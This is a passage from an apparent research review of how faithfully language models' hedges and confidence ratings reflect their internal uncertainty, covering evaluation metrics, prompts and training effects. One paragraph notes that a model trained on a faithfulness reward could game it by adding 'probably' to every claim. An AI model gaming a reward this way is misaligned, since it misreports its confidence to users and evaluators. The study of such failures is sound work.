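The model's confidence can vary widely around the average. "I think" would also have a value of 0.7 if the model used it half the time at 0.95 and half the time at 0.45. Liu and Cohan therefore measure how much the average differs from the model's internal confidence on new sentences, first within the same task and then on other tasks. A small difference means that someone who knew how the model usually uses the phrase could estimate the model's internal confidence from it.

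The phrases must also have different values. If "certainly", "probably" and "perhaps" all have values near 0.7, the averages may be stable, but a reader learns nothing from the choice of phrase. Liu and Cohan measure how widely the values are spread within each task and whether the phrases keep the same order between tasks. Repeating the ordering test without the unhedged sentences helps, because in several models much of the apparent consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, rather than from a stable order among the hedges.

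A phrase can pass all these tests and still mislead people who read it in the ordinary way, so evaluators who care about users also need to measure how decisive the phrase sounds to people.

### Averaging over levels of confidence

The simplest score is the average faithfulness of all the answers, but it rewards models for being confident. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 0.95 on 90 questions and 0.3 on ten, and sounds completely certain every time. Its average faithfulness is 0.885, even though it never expresses its low confidence on the last ten.

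Yona and colleagues correct for this with a score called conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. They sort answers into ten bins by internal confidence, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. They average faithfulness within each bin and then average the bins, so each bin counts equally, however many answers it contains. In the example, averaging the two occupied bins gives 0.625. This makes comparisons fairer between models that differ in how often their internal confidence is high.

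The score can be misleading when some bins are empty. If a perfectly faithful model's internal confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1, six of the ten bins have no answers. If the evaluator gives each empty bin a score of 0.5, the model gets 0.7 instead of 1.

Gani and colleagues propose a variant, cMFG\*, that covers only the range of confidence the model shows. They divide the answers equally among bins, then weight each bin by how much of the confidence scale it covers. The faithful model in the example would score 1.

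### How a model can score well without tracking anything

Both scores can be higher for one model than another even when neither model's wording depends on its internal confidence, which matters for anyone choosing or training a model. Suppose a model always sounds completely certain. As its internal confidence goes from 0 to 1, the gap shrinks evenly from 1 to 0, so the average gap is 0.5 and cMFG is 0.5. If a model instead always sounds half sure, the gap is never more than 0.5 and averages 0.25, so cMFG is 0.75.

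Published descriptions of the baseline obscure this. Yona and colleagues say a model scores 0.5 if it always answers decisively or answers "at a random level of decisiveness". They are right about the model that always answers decisively. A model with random decisiveness scores 0.5 if it picks between sounding certainly right and certainly wrong, but 0.67 if it picks evenly from the whole scale. Liu and Cohan state that a model scores 0.5 if its decisiveness is completely unrelated to its confidence. By their formula, averaged evenly over all confidence levels, unrelated wording can score from 0.5 to 0.75. The highest score in the 2024 paper, 0.70, falls within that range.

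With cMFG\*, constant wording can score even higher. If internal confidence ranges only from 0.6 to 1, a model that always sounds 80% sure is off by 0.1 on average and scores 0.9. The best constant wording expresses the confidence at the middle of the range, and it scores 1 minus a quarter of the range's width. Evaluators can calculate this score for each model and report it as a baseline.

The table shows how several patterns of wording would score if internal confidence were spread evenly over the range.

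| How sure the model sounds | Score over 0 to 1 | Score over 0.6 to 1 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always certain (1.0) | 0.50 | 0.80 | Undefined |
| Always half sure (0.5) | 0.75 | 0.70 | Undefined |
| Always fairly sure (0.8) | 0.66 | 0.90 | Undefined |
| A random level from 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.65 | About 0 |
| Halfway between its confidence and certainty | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1 |
| From 0.9 to 1.0, rising with its confidence | 0.55 | 0.82 | 1 |

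The second and fifth rows have the same score over the full range. The model in the fifth row always sounds too sure, but readers could still tell where its confidence is lowest, which they could not do with the model that always sounds half sure. Only the rank correlation distinguishes the two models, so an evaluator must report it as well. The rank correlation is undefined when the wording is constant, because there is no order to compare. The evaluator should record this as a failure to track confidence rather than leave it out.

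A rank correlation is not enough by itself either. The model in the last row ranks its answers perfectly, but its wording ranges only from "almost certain" to "certain", so few readers would notice the difference.

Researchers should correlate hedging with internal uncertainty across individual answers within one task. Liu and colleagues' main table instead reports the correlation between each model's average decisiveness and its average confidence across sets of questions. A model can hedge more on hard subjects even if its hedges don't indicate which individual answers are less certain. Using numerical self-ratings instead of hedges, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between averages but only 0.135 across individual answers.

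This problem is most serious when developers use faithfulness as a training reward. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, warn that faithfulness metrics do not penalise a model for repeating one hedge, and that reinforcement learning tends to make outputs less varied. A model could therefore gain much of the reward by learning to add "probably" to every claim.

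### Signs of a bad measurement

Different estimators of a model's internal confidence can give different results for the same text. Gani and colleagues compared decisiveness with internal confidence over whole reasoning traces and found a rank correlation of 0.63 using DeepConf but 0.10 using sampling consistency. An evaluator's conclusion about the same models would have depended heavily on which estimator they used.

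The estimator that agrees best with the hedges is not necessarily the most accurate. Gani and colleagues note that DeepConf follows the local wording of a trace. A tentative sentence may have many possible next words simply because it can be phrased in many ways, which would lower the DeepConf score along with decisiveness even if the model did not doubt the claim. Liu and colleagues chose sampling consistency partly because other estimators agreed poorly with decisiveness in early tests. Choosing an estimator for its agreement with decisiveness risks building the desired answer into the measurement. It is safer to choose the estimator before comparing it with the hedges, or to report several.

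Another sign is that scores bunch together, usually near the top. If internal confidence and decisiveness both stay above 0.9, they differ by less than 0.1, so faithfulness looks excellent whether or not decisiveness tracks confidence. The rank correlation also becomes unreliable, because with 20 samples and no partial points, sampling consistency can take only three values from 0.9 to 1, and chance largely determines which one an answer receives. Zhang and colleagues found that bunching explained much of the weak association in their data. A low correlation may therefore mean that the questions were too easy to reveal a link. A plot of both sets of scores will show the bunching, and harder questions may fix it.

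An estimator's meaning can also change between settings. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors*, a higher probability for the final answer predicted that the answer was correct when reasoning was off, but that it was wrong when the same model had reasoning on. An evaluator who checked the measure in only one setting would misinterpret it in the other.

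## How closely models' hedging phrases follow their internal uncertainty

In 2024, Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested whether commercial models' hedges reflect how consistently the models answer, using two sets of short factual questions. The highest score was 0.70 out of 1, and a model could score at least as high with hedges unrelated to its confidence.

### Hedging without special instructions

In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models from 2024 and early 2025 and to ten datasets, ranging from trivia to mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They used cMFG, the score that averages faithfulness over levels of internal confidence. When the prompt did not mention uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. A model that always sounds certain should score about 0.5, and these models behaved much like that, often writing no hedges. Their average decisiveness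 stayed close to 1 even when their internal confidence was low.

The lowest scores are hard to explain by overconfident wording. For example, Tulu3-70B scored 0.13 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. A model that always sounds certain could score that low if its internal confidence were close to zero throughout, or if the scoring counted confidence levels with no answers as zeros. The second explanation seems more likely, so small differences between models' averages may not mean much.

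More recent models also hedge too rarely when nobody asks them to. *Wrong with Confidence* tested five open models in May 2026, including Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, and told them to answer accurately and concisely. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so the hedges were informative, but they were so rare that they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. The request to be concise may have discouraged hedging. Because the researchers measured correctness rather than internal confidence, the hedges may have failed to reflect the models' confidence, or that confidence may have been a poor guide to correctness.

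The researchers then removed a key detail from each question, so that one about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they answered anyway, they often had to guess, and 52.0% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. Yet they hedged 27.3% of these wrong answers, not significantly more than the 22.3% for complete questions. Only 5.7% of the answers mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed.

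Some of Liu and colleagues' figures suggest that training on people's preferences weakens the link between wording and confidence. Across datasets, the correlation between average decisiveness and average internal confidence was 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B before instruction tuning and −0.09 after. For Tulu3-8B, it fell from 0.40 after training on example responses to −0.08 after preference training. This would fit with raters' dislike of hedges. However, Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no correlation even before instruction tuning, and all these correlations are between dataset averages, not individual answers.

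### Prompts modelled on human metacognition

Asking models to hedge helps somewhat. Liu and colleagues tried four short instructions to express uncertainty, and average scores rose to between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best instruction for each model and dataset. None was consistently best. Tao and colleagues likewise found that most models hedge poorly without explicit prompting or further training.

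Liu and colleagues also tried 12 more elaborate strategies on five models. One, which allowed the models to signal uncertainty with filler words as people do, raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08 compared with a simple instruction to hedge. Promising a reward for matching words to confidence worked about as well, so the improvement wasn't specific to fillers.

In the researchers' own method, a second model writes instructions inspired by metacognition, people's ability to monitor their own thinking. The most successful version describes the model as good at sensing how reliable its answers are and gives examples of hedging phrases. It raised models' average scores by up to 0.24 compared with the simple instruction, and by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction, with little effect on accuracy. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from the simple instruction 83% of the time.

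Liu and colleagues tested which part of the instructions mattered by removing the description of metacognition and keeping the examples. The table shows the scores on PopQA. A range means the score differed depending on which of the two models wrote the instructions.

| Model | Simple instruction | Hedging examples only | Examples and metacognitive description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
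| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The examples alone produced about half of the gain for Gemini and most of it for the other three models. The description added to the gain for every model, but some of the improvement could come from models sounding less certain about everything rather than from better access to their own uncertainty. A model that always sounds half sure would score 0.75 on this measure, as high as the best result in the table.

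### Methods designed to improve factual calibration

Liu and colleagues combined the simple instruction with three methods other researchers had developed to bring confidence closer to accuracy. They tested each on four models and four datasets, where the instruction alone scored between 0.51 and 0.62.

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence by a single factor, which developers fit using questions with known answers. It raised the faithfulness score in eight of the 16 combinations and lowered it in five. Fact-and-Reflection, which prompts a model to gather facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence, reduced the scores to between 0.17 and 0.29. Shifting Attention to Relevance, which estimates uncertainty by giving more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning, reduced the scores to between 0.10 and 0.17.

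Liu and colleagues conclude that methods for factual calibration can harm faithful calibration. The evidence is strongest for Fact-and-Reflection, because that method changes what the model writes. Shifting Attention to Relevance estimates confidence, so its low scores may reflect a change in the measurement rather than worse hedging. The results still give developers reason not to assume that improving factual calibration will also make a model's hedges more faithful.

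### Whether a phrase keeps its meaning

Liu and Cohan tested whether models use each hedge consistently, even if people use it differently. They told 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to hedge when uncertain, using at most one hedge per sentence. They then checked how well the average confidence behind each hedge predicted the model's confidence in new sentences.

For GPT-5, these predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets. An error of 0.26 is larger than the difference between the probabilities people associate with "highly likely" (0.90) and "likely" (0.70). Someone who had learned what GPT-5's phrases meant on one task could therefore badly misjudge its confidence on another.

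Part of the reason is that the confidence behind a phrase depends on how hard the task is. For GPT-5 and several other models, the correlation between a phrase's average confidence and the model's accuracy on each dataset was above 0.6. "Probably" tends to reflect less confidence on a hard dataset than on an easy one, because the models do not fully adjust their choice of phrase to the difficulty. A reader who knows that a task is hard for the model could therefore trust all its phrases less.

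Other models' phrases seem more stable. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose only from 0.08 to 0.12. But its phrases also had nearly the same meaning, with a standard deviation of only 8% of their average. If the average confidence was 0.85, a typical phrase would differ from it by about 0.07, so a reader could learn little from the choice of phrase. Liu and Cohan report that internal confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within a task, so the models did have different levels of confidence to express.

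### Whether to hedge and which hedge to use

A model's hedging phrases might stay in the same order of confidence even if the exact confidence each one reflects changes between datasets. For example, "probably" could always reflect more confidence than "perhaps". Liu and Cohan tested this by correlating the order of each model's phrases between datasets, with and without unhedged sentences as a separate category.

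| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Rank correlation with unhedged sentences | Rank correlation without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Qwen3-32B's correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27, so its hedges did not keep a stable order. Including unhedged sentences can hide this instability. Suppose a model is most confident when it doesn't hedge, on both trivia and mathematics, but the order of its confidence when it uses "probably", "I think" and "perhaps" on trivia is reversed on mathematics. The rank correlation for the three hedges is −1. Adding the unhedged sentences, which rank first on both subjects, raises it to 0.2.

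For most of these models, a reader can therefore learn more from whether a sentence contains a hedge than from which hedge it contains. It would be safer to treat both "probably" and "perhaps" as signs that the model is less sure than usual than to assign a percentage to each. Listeners may treat human hesitations similarly, since Brennan and Williams found no support for a difference in meaning between "uh" and "um". Among the models, Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, as its hedges kept their order well even when the unhedged sentences were excluded.

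Models sometimes hedge even when they are confident, so the presence of a hedge can mislead. In plots for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B, Liu and Cohan found that phrases with higher average model confidence tended to have a larger gap between that confidence and how sure the phrase sounds to people. When a model's confidence is close to 1, its wording cannot overstate that confidence by much, so a large gap must mostly come from phrases that sound too doubtful. Liu and Cohan suggest that models may use these phrases automatically, and that hedges with low average confidence are more likely to express genuine uncertainty.

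*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes a case in which hedges such as "I think" made DeepSeek-V3.1 sound much less sure than it was. The model was choosing between two ways to make yourself sneeze, and correctly picked looking into sunlight. Its answers agreed when the question was repeated, even though its response was hedged.

Liu and Cohan also tested a metacognitive prompt on four models, and the differences in confidence between phrases shrank in all four. The standard deviation fell from 29% of the average to 13% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 22% to 15% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This adds to the suspicion that such prompts improve faithfulness scores partly by making models sound more cautious overall. The prompts may bring a model's wording closer to its confidence on average while making its choice of phrase less informative.

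### Faithfulness in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long trace before they answer, so they have many more chances to express doubt. Gani and colleagues tested seven models, including some non-reasoning models for comparison, on five datasets of difficult questions in mathematics, science, law and other subjects. They scored how decisive each step of a trace was and compared the scores with three estimates of the model's internal confidence. The table shows the average faithfulness of two reasoning models, and the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence across steps, averaged over models, datasets and prompts.

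| Estimate of internal confidence | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B | Rank correlation across steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Confidence Chain (hidden states and probabilities) | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| DeepConf (token probabilities) | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.16 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B is more faithful by the first two estimates and QwQ-32B by the third. Gani and colleagues do not report what a model would score if it used the same wording regardless of its uncertainty, so the correlations are better evidence than the scores of whether models hedge more when they are less certain. The correlations are positive for all three estimates but weak for two. DeepConf has the strongest correlation but probably exaggerates the link, because the wording also affects its estimate.

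The models sounded less sure on harder questions, but not by nearly enough to match their accuracy. QwQ-32B answered 86.9% of a set of mathematics competition problems correctly and 11.2% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Its average decisiveness fell only from 0.75 to 0.55. Its internal confidence, measured by sampling consistency, fell even less, from 0.79 to 0.70. The wording was therefore not the main problem, because the model's steps also stayed fairly consistent when its answers were usually wrong. (A trace can contain many correct steps and still reach a wrong answer, so confidence in the steps need not equal accuracy.)

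Prompts that had improved ordinary models' faithfulness scores did not do the same for reasoning models. Gani and colleagues tried a short instruction to express confidence faithfully, both alone and with the metacognitive prompt from *MetaFaith*. Accuracy improved, but average faithfulness hardly changed under any of the three estimates.

Further training can strengthen or weaken the match between a model's wording and its internal confidence. Qwen3-8B sounded much less sure than its token probabilities suggested, and scored 0.55 on Humanity's Last Exam. A version trained on reasoning traces from a larger DeepSeek model had lower internal confidence and more decisive wording, and scored 0.79.

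### Whether doubts in a trace behave like hesitations

A person usually says "um" because they are having difficulty at that moment. A model may write "wait" for a similar reason, or because it has learned that reasoning traces usually contain the word.

Gani and colleagues found signs of the second explanation. They compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B with versions that other researchers had trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces in mathematics and science. On graduate-level questions, this training reduced Llama's average decisiveness from 0.80 to 0.46 and Qwen's from 0.96 to 0.58. The retrained models hesitated, questioned themselves and corrected themselves more, but their internal confidence stayed high. The Recurrent Confidence Chain estimate rose slightly for both models, while DeepConf rose for Llama and fell only from 0.91 to 0.82 for Qwen. The models may have learned to express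 doubt as DeepSeek-R1 does without becoming correspondingly less sure. These averages don't show whether hedging follows uncertainty from step to step, though, because a model that expresses too much doubt overall could still express most of it at its least certain steps.

Studies of individual words suggest that models' expressions of doubt cluster where the models are uncertain. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) measured how widely a model's probabilities were spread over possible next tokens. "Maybe", "perhaps", "wait" and "check" were among the most common words in the 5% of tokens in each trace where the spread was widest. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) found that models gave lower probabilities to tokens in sentences such as "Is that possible?" than to tokens in sentences that restated the problem.

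These findings do not show that the model doubts its answer, because the uncertainty may be about what to write next. When a model writes "wait", the main alternative may be to carry on with the next step, so it could be sure of an answer but undecided about whether to check it. *Understanding Aha Moments* also found that token-level uncertainty rose with difficulty on a number puzzle but fell on another task as it got harder.

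"Wait" is particularly ambiguous. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) used GPT-5 to find where four models expressed uncertainty while solving mathematics problems. "Wait" appeared in 73.0% of these cases, "maybe" in 32.9% and "hmm" in 8.3%. But *Oops, Wait* (2026) found that "wait" usually introduces a new idea or a reconsideration only until the probability of the final answer suddenly rises. After that, the model has typically reached its solution and is checking or restating it. Counting every "wait" as doubt would therefore mistake some of this checking for uncertainty.

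Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, tried to separate the two. For each of seven models, they made a list of hedging words and a list of checking words from 90 of its traces, without using information about which answers were correct. They then scored each trace by dividing its number of hedging words by one more than its number of checking words, on the idea that a doubt matters less if the model goes on to check it. A trace with six hedges and two checks scores 6/(2 + 1) = 2, while one with six hedges and no checks scores 6.

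On three sets of multiple-choice questions, this ratio predicted whether answers were correct with an average AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.74 for semantic entropy calculated from ten answers and 0.70 for trace length. The words in a single trace were therefore about as informative as repeated sampling on these questions, and they did not seem to predict correctness only because hard questions produce longer traces.

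The clearest result was for traces with no hedges, about a quarter of the total, whose answers were correct 96.1% of the time, compared with about 80% overall. This implies that answers after at least one hedge were still correct about 75% of the time. The absence of hedges is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a hedge is only weak evidence that it is wrong. The absence of an "um" or "uh" is less informative in human speech, because speakers don't say either before most of their delays.

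How often the absence of hedges is useful depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no hedges for 53.3% of the questions, and 98.1% of those answers were correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced only seven traces without hedges, four of which had correct answers. Both models, like Grok 4.1 Fast, provide summaries of their reasoning instead of the full traces, which may leave out hedges. *U-Space* found words from a fixed list of uncertainty terms in only 4% of Gemma 4's traces on trivia questions. The absence of those words would be almost no help in judging a trivia answer.

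Other evidence on correctness is mixed. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) studied how models classify classroom discussions and found that words such as "might" and "could" were more common in incorrect reasoning. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined individual traces from Qwen3-8B on mathematics competition problems and noted that words such as "wait" and "alternatively" may be more common in correct traces. The second observation comes from a few case studies, but it is plausible because rethinking can lead a model to the right answer.

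Doubts in a model's reasoning trace resemble human hesitations in that they tend to mark difficult points, they have several causes, and their meaning depends on the habits of whoever produces them. But a developer can train a model to write many more of them without making it much less sure, so anyone who wants to use them as a warning should first test them on that model.

### Describing the range of possible answers

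A hedge on a single answer doesn't reveal what else the model might have said. Someone who reads "It's most likely Paris, but it could also be Marseille" knows which alternative to check, whereas someone who reads "It's probably Paris" knows only to be careful.

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested whether models can describe the range of answers they would give. They sampled 50 answers to each question and compared them with the model's own summary. They hid a word in a further answer and had a second model predict it twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. The two predictions should match if the summary contains the same information as the answers, so the score is the average difference between them, and lower is better.

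The table shows results for four of the 16 ordinary models they tested, averaged over three sets of factual questions and multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | One ordinary answer | Asked to summarise the possibilities | Asked to reason first, then summarise | Shown 20 of its own answers, then asked to summarise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Phi 4 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 | 96 | 101 | 87 |
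| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Asking these models to describe their uncertainty produced results no better, and usually worse, than a single answer that expressed no uncertainty. The results for Qwen2.5 72B show why. On 46% of questions, its sampled answers differed in meaning, so a single answer hid real uncertainty. But when the model reasoned first, it listed several possibilities on 36% of questions even though its sampled answers all agreed. Its summaries often included alternatives that it would rarely, if ever, have given as an answer.

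Four reasoning models did no better. QwQ-32B, for example, scored 96 with an ordinary answer and 105 with a summary. In its final version, *SelfReflect* (2026) reports that explicit fine-tuning did not solve the problem either.

Models did much better when Kirchhof and colleagues showed them a sample of their own answers. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5 72B's summaries scored 88, and those written by people who had read its answers scored 90. The method took about three times as long as writing one answer. It also ties the summary to the model's uncertainty by design, because the summary is based on answers the model has just produced. The score does not reward brevity, so a list of all 50 answers would probably do very well, though few readers would find it useful.

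### Putting a known probability into words

Models might also hedge badly because they choose words poorly, even when they know the probability. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested this by giving nine models the probabilities directly. Each prompt contained 100 estimates of the chance of an event, such as a flood or a severe drug reaction. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". It also had to choose one of seven phrases for how certain the forecast was, which depended on how closely the estimates agreed.

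The researchers scored the models from 0 to 1 on how well stronger phrases matched higher numbers, and deducted points for phrases a model never used. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, followed by Qwen3-32B with 0.78. GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrase for the same estimates. Its choices differed from published reference values for the phrases by an average of 0.08, while seven of the other models were off by 0.24 to 0.41.

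All nine models did much worse at describing how certain the forecast was. None scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of the estimates. Stating the centre and concentration of the estimates in the prompt did not help, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble choosing words rather than analysing the numbers.

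The test may exaggerate this weakness, because all the forecasts were fairly precise. For events with a probability near 50%, the standard deviation of the estimates was only about 1.6 to 7 percentage points. A careful person might call all of these forecasts fairly certain and never use "completely uncertain", but the scoring would penalise them for it. When the researchers scored the choices by the actual variance of the forecasts, GPT-5.4's result rose to 0.57.

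GPT-5.4's success with likelihood suggests that a strong model can choose a suitable phrase once it has a probability to express. It may have more trouble getting that probability from its own internal state, which would fit models' failure to summarise their answers without seeing them first. But Kirchhof and colleagues tested different, mostly older models, so nobody has yet shown both results in the same model.

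### Which conditions for an honest hedge models meet

Models partly meet the first condition, that hedges vary with internal confidence. For most of the models in Liu and Cohan's closer analysis, confidence was reliably higher in sentences without hedges than in sentences with them, at least when the prompt asked for hedges. The choice of hedge was a much weaker sign of confidence. Without such a prompt, the models in *MetaFaith* mostly sounded certain regardless of their confidence. In reasoning traces, the link between wording and confidence is weak by two of the three estimates.

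None of these studies shows that internal uncertainty helps cause the hedge, which is the second condition, because none of the researchers changed a model's internal confidence to see whether its hedges changed. Summaries of sampled answers come closest, since they are designed to reflect variation in the model's answers.

Most of the evidence on whether readers interpret the hedges correctly is indirect, because researchers usually had another model judge how sure a sentence sounds. By those judgments, models with no special instructions sound much too certain. GPT-5.4 can match phrases to published values when the prompt supplies the probabilities, but that does not show that its hedges match its own uncertainty.

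Models most clearly fail the fourth condition, that the link between hedges and uncertainty survives new tasks and pressure to sound sure. GPT-5's phrases changed meaning between tasks, and metacognitive prompts stopped improving faithfulness when Gani and colleagues applied them to reasoning models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's phrases were more stable, but mainly because they all reflected similar levels of confidence. For now, a hedge is a reason to check a short factual answer, but readers can't assume that an unhedged answer is reliable.

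## What a model's stated confidence reports

Researchers have changed models' internal states to see whether the confidence they express changes too. Most of this work measures confidence through ratings rather than hedges, typically by asking the model how likely its answer is to be correct on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings are easier to study because researchers don't have to judge how much confidence a phrase like "I believe" expresses.

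A model's confidence ratings are relevant to its hedges because both describe its own certainty. If the ratings don't match the model's internal confidence even when a prompt asks for them, we have less reason to expect its unprompted hedges to match it. But a rating usually comes after the answer, while a hedge often comes before it. Politeness or habit can also produce a hedge.

Different ways of asking for confidence give different results. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small Qwen2.5 models on factual questions and mathematics. They asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a correct answer scored 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0.

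The researchers decided in advance that the formats should correlate at 0.60 or more if they measured the same thing. The correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices, and −0.07 between numbers and choices. Under the scoring rule, answering scores better on average than passing only if the chance of being right is above two-thirds. Yet when the models gave a rating of 90 or more, they passed 26.8% of the time. Labels such as "fairly confident" are close to hedges, so their weak correlation with numbers suggests that results on ratings may not hold for hedges.

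### Ratings near the top of the scale

Zhang and colleagues compared the stated confidence ratings of 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with the models' internal confidence. On eight of the ten tasks, internal confidence was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. The correlation between the two measures across individual answers averaged 0.135, a level at which one accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other.

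They also compared instruction-tuned models with their base versions, which had only been pretrained. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct, was 0.287 for the tuned models and 0.191 for the base models. The tuned models' ratings correlated slightly better with their probabilities (0.172 versus 0.118), but the difference could be due to chance. Instruction tuning therefore seems to make ratings more exaggerated without clearly making them more informative.

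The comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning, because the base models saw two worked examples with ratings while the tuned models received only instructions. Zhang and colleagues found that example ratings influence the ratings a model gives. Ghosh and colleagues had also planned to compare a base model with its tuned version, but they had to abandon the test because the base model used essentially two of the five labels, "certain" and "no idea".

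Ratings lose information when they bunch together. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 to three answers but rates its confidence in each as 9 out of 10. A reader cannot tell from the ratings which answer to check, though the probabilities would have shown this. Zhang and colleagues call stated confidence a "lossy channel" for this reason. Smaller base models often gave ratings of 8 or 10. In larger tuned models, the probabilities were often close to 1, which left little variation to report.

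In the models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, 13,121 of 15,000 numerical confidence ratings were 90 or higher. The researchers compared stated confidence with two other measures, the agreement among ten sampled answers and probes of the models' activations, and found a pooled correlation of only 0.086. Those two measures agreed moderately with each other in most cases, so the models' activations and repeated answers contained information about uncertainty that their stated confidence did not convey.

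Spreading the ratings out only partly helps. Zhang and colleagues found that more varied ratings tended to correlate better with the model's probabilities but also to be further from them. Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt raised the ratings and weakened their link to the probabilities. Telling models to base their ratings on those probabilities made no significant difference.

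Confidence scores can lose information and still have a low calibration error. Ghosh and colleagues compared calibrated versions of three confidence measures on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. They also calculated resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between answers with different confidence scores (higher is better).

| Measure of confidence | Calibration error | Resolution |
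|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.037 | 0.032 |
| Probe of activations | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.070 | 0.064 |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error of the three measures, but it was the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. Of the three, it came closest to giving every answer a 28% chance of being right, which would score 0 on both calibration error and separation.

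A model's stated confidence can be useful even when it carries only weak information. In a small test, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano. The most common answer was correct 73.1% of the time. Weighting each answer by a confidence rating from 0 to 10 raised accuracy to 78.3%, but weighting by three verbal levels, such as "moderately confident", raised it only to 75.3%.

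### Predicting whether a model will stand by its answer

If ratings are poor guides to correctness, they may reflect something else. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested one possibility in three steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A separate prompt shows the model its answer and asks how likely it is to be correct. The model chooses one of ten labels, such as "highly likely", or gives a number from 0 to 100.
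3. Another prompt shows the answer again and asks the model either to commit to it, so that a fictitious user will see it, or to abstain and reply "I don't know".

The first two prompts do not mention the third. Kumaran could therefore test whether stated confidence better predicted the later decision or the correctness of the answer. He made the same comparison for the chosen option's token probability, which he first adjusted using separate questions.

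Four models answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning. Their confidence labels predicted correctness with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.65, not far above chance. The labels predicted the decision to abstain better, with AUROCs higher by a median of 0.13. Token probability predicted correctness better than the labels did, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.80, and it predicted the decision to abstain about equally well.

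Stated confidence also predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in four reasoning models, by a median of 0.16. The comparison with token probability is less clear for these models, because the probability of the final answer is often close to 1 by the time they write it. Kumaran instead measured token probability near the end of the reasoning, and stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven cases where both were available.

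### Removing what ratings share with token probability

The difference between the two AUROCs does not by itself show that ratings reflect anything other than an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its estimate is below 50%, it will commit to every answer it rates at 60%, even if four in ten of them are wrong. The rating then predicts the decision to abstain perfectly but correctness only roughly, because the decision depends on the rating.

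Kumaran tested this simpler account by removing the part of each rating that token probability could predict. For example, if answers with a token probability of 0.7 are typically rated 0.8, an answer rated 0.95 has a remainder of 0.15. He reasoned that if ratings were just noisy estimates of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither correctness nor the decision. He also removed from token probability the part that ratings could predict. The table shows median AUROCs for the four models that answered without reasoning.

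| Measure after removing the shared part | Predicting abstention | Predicting correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.69 |

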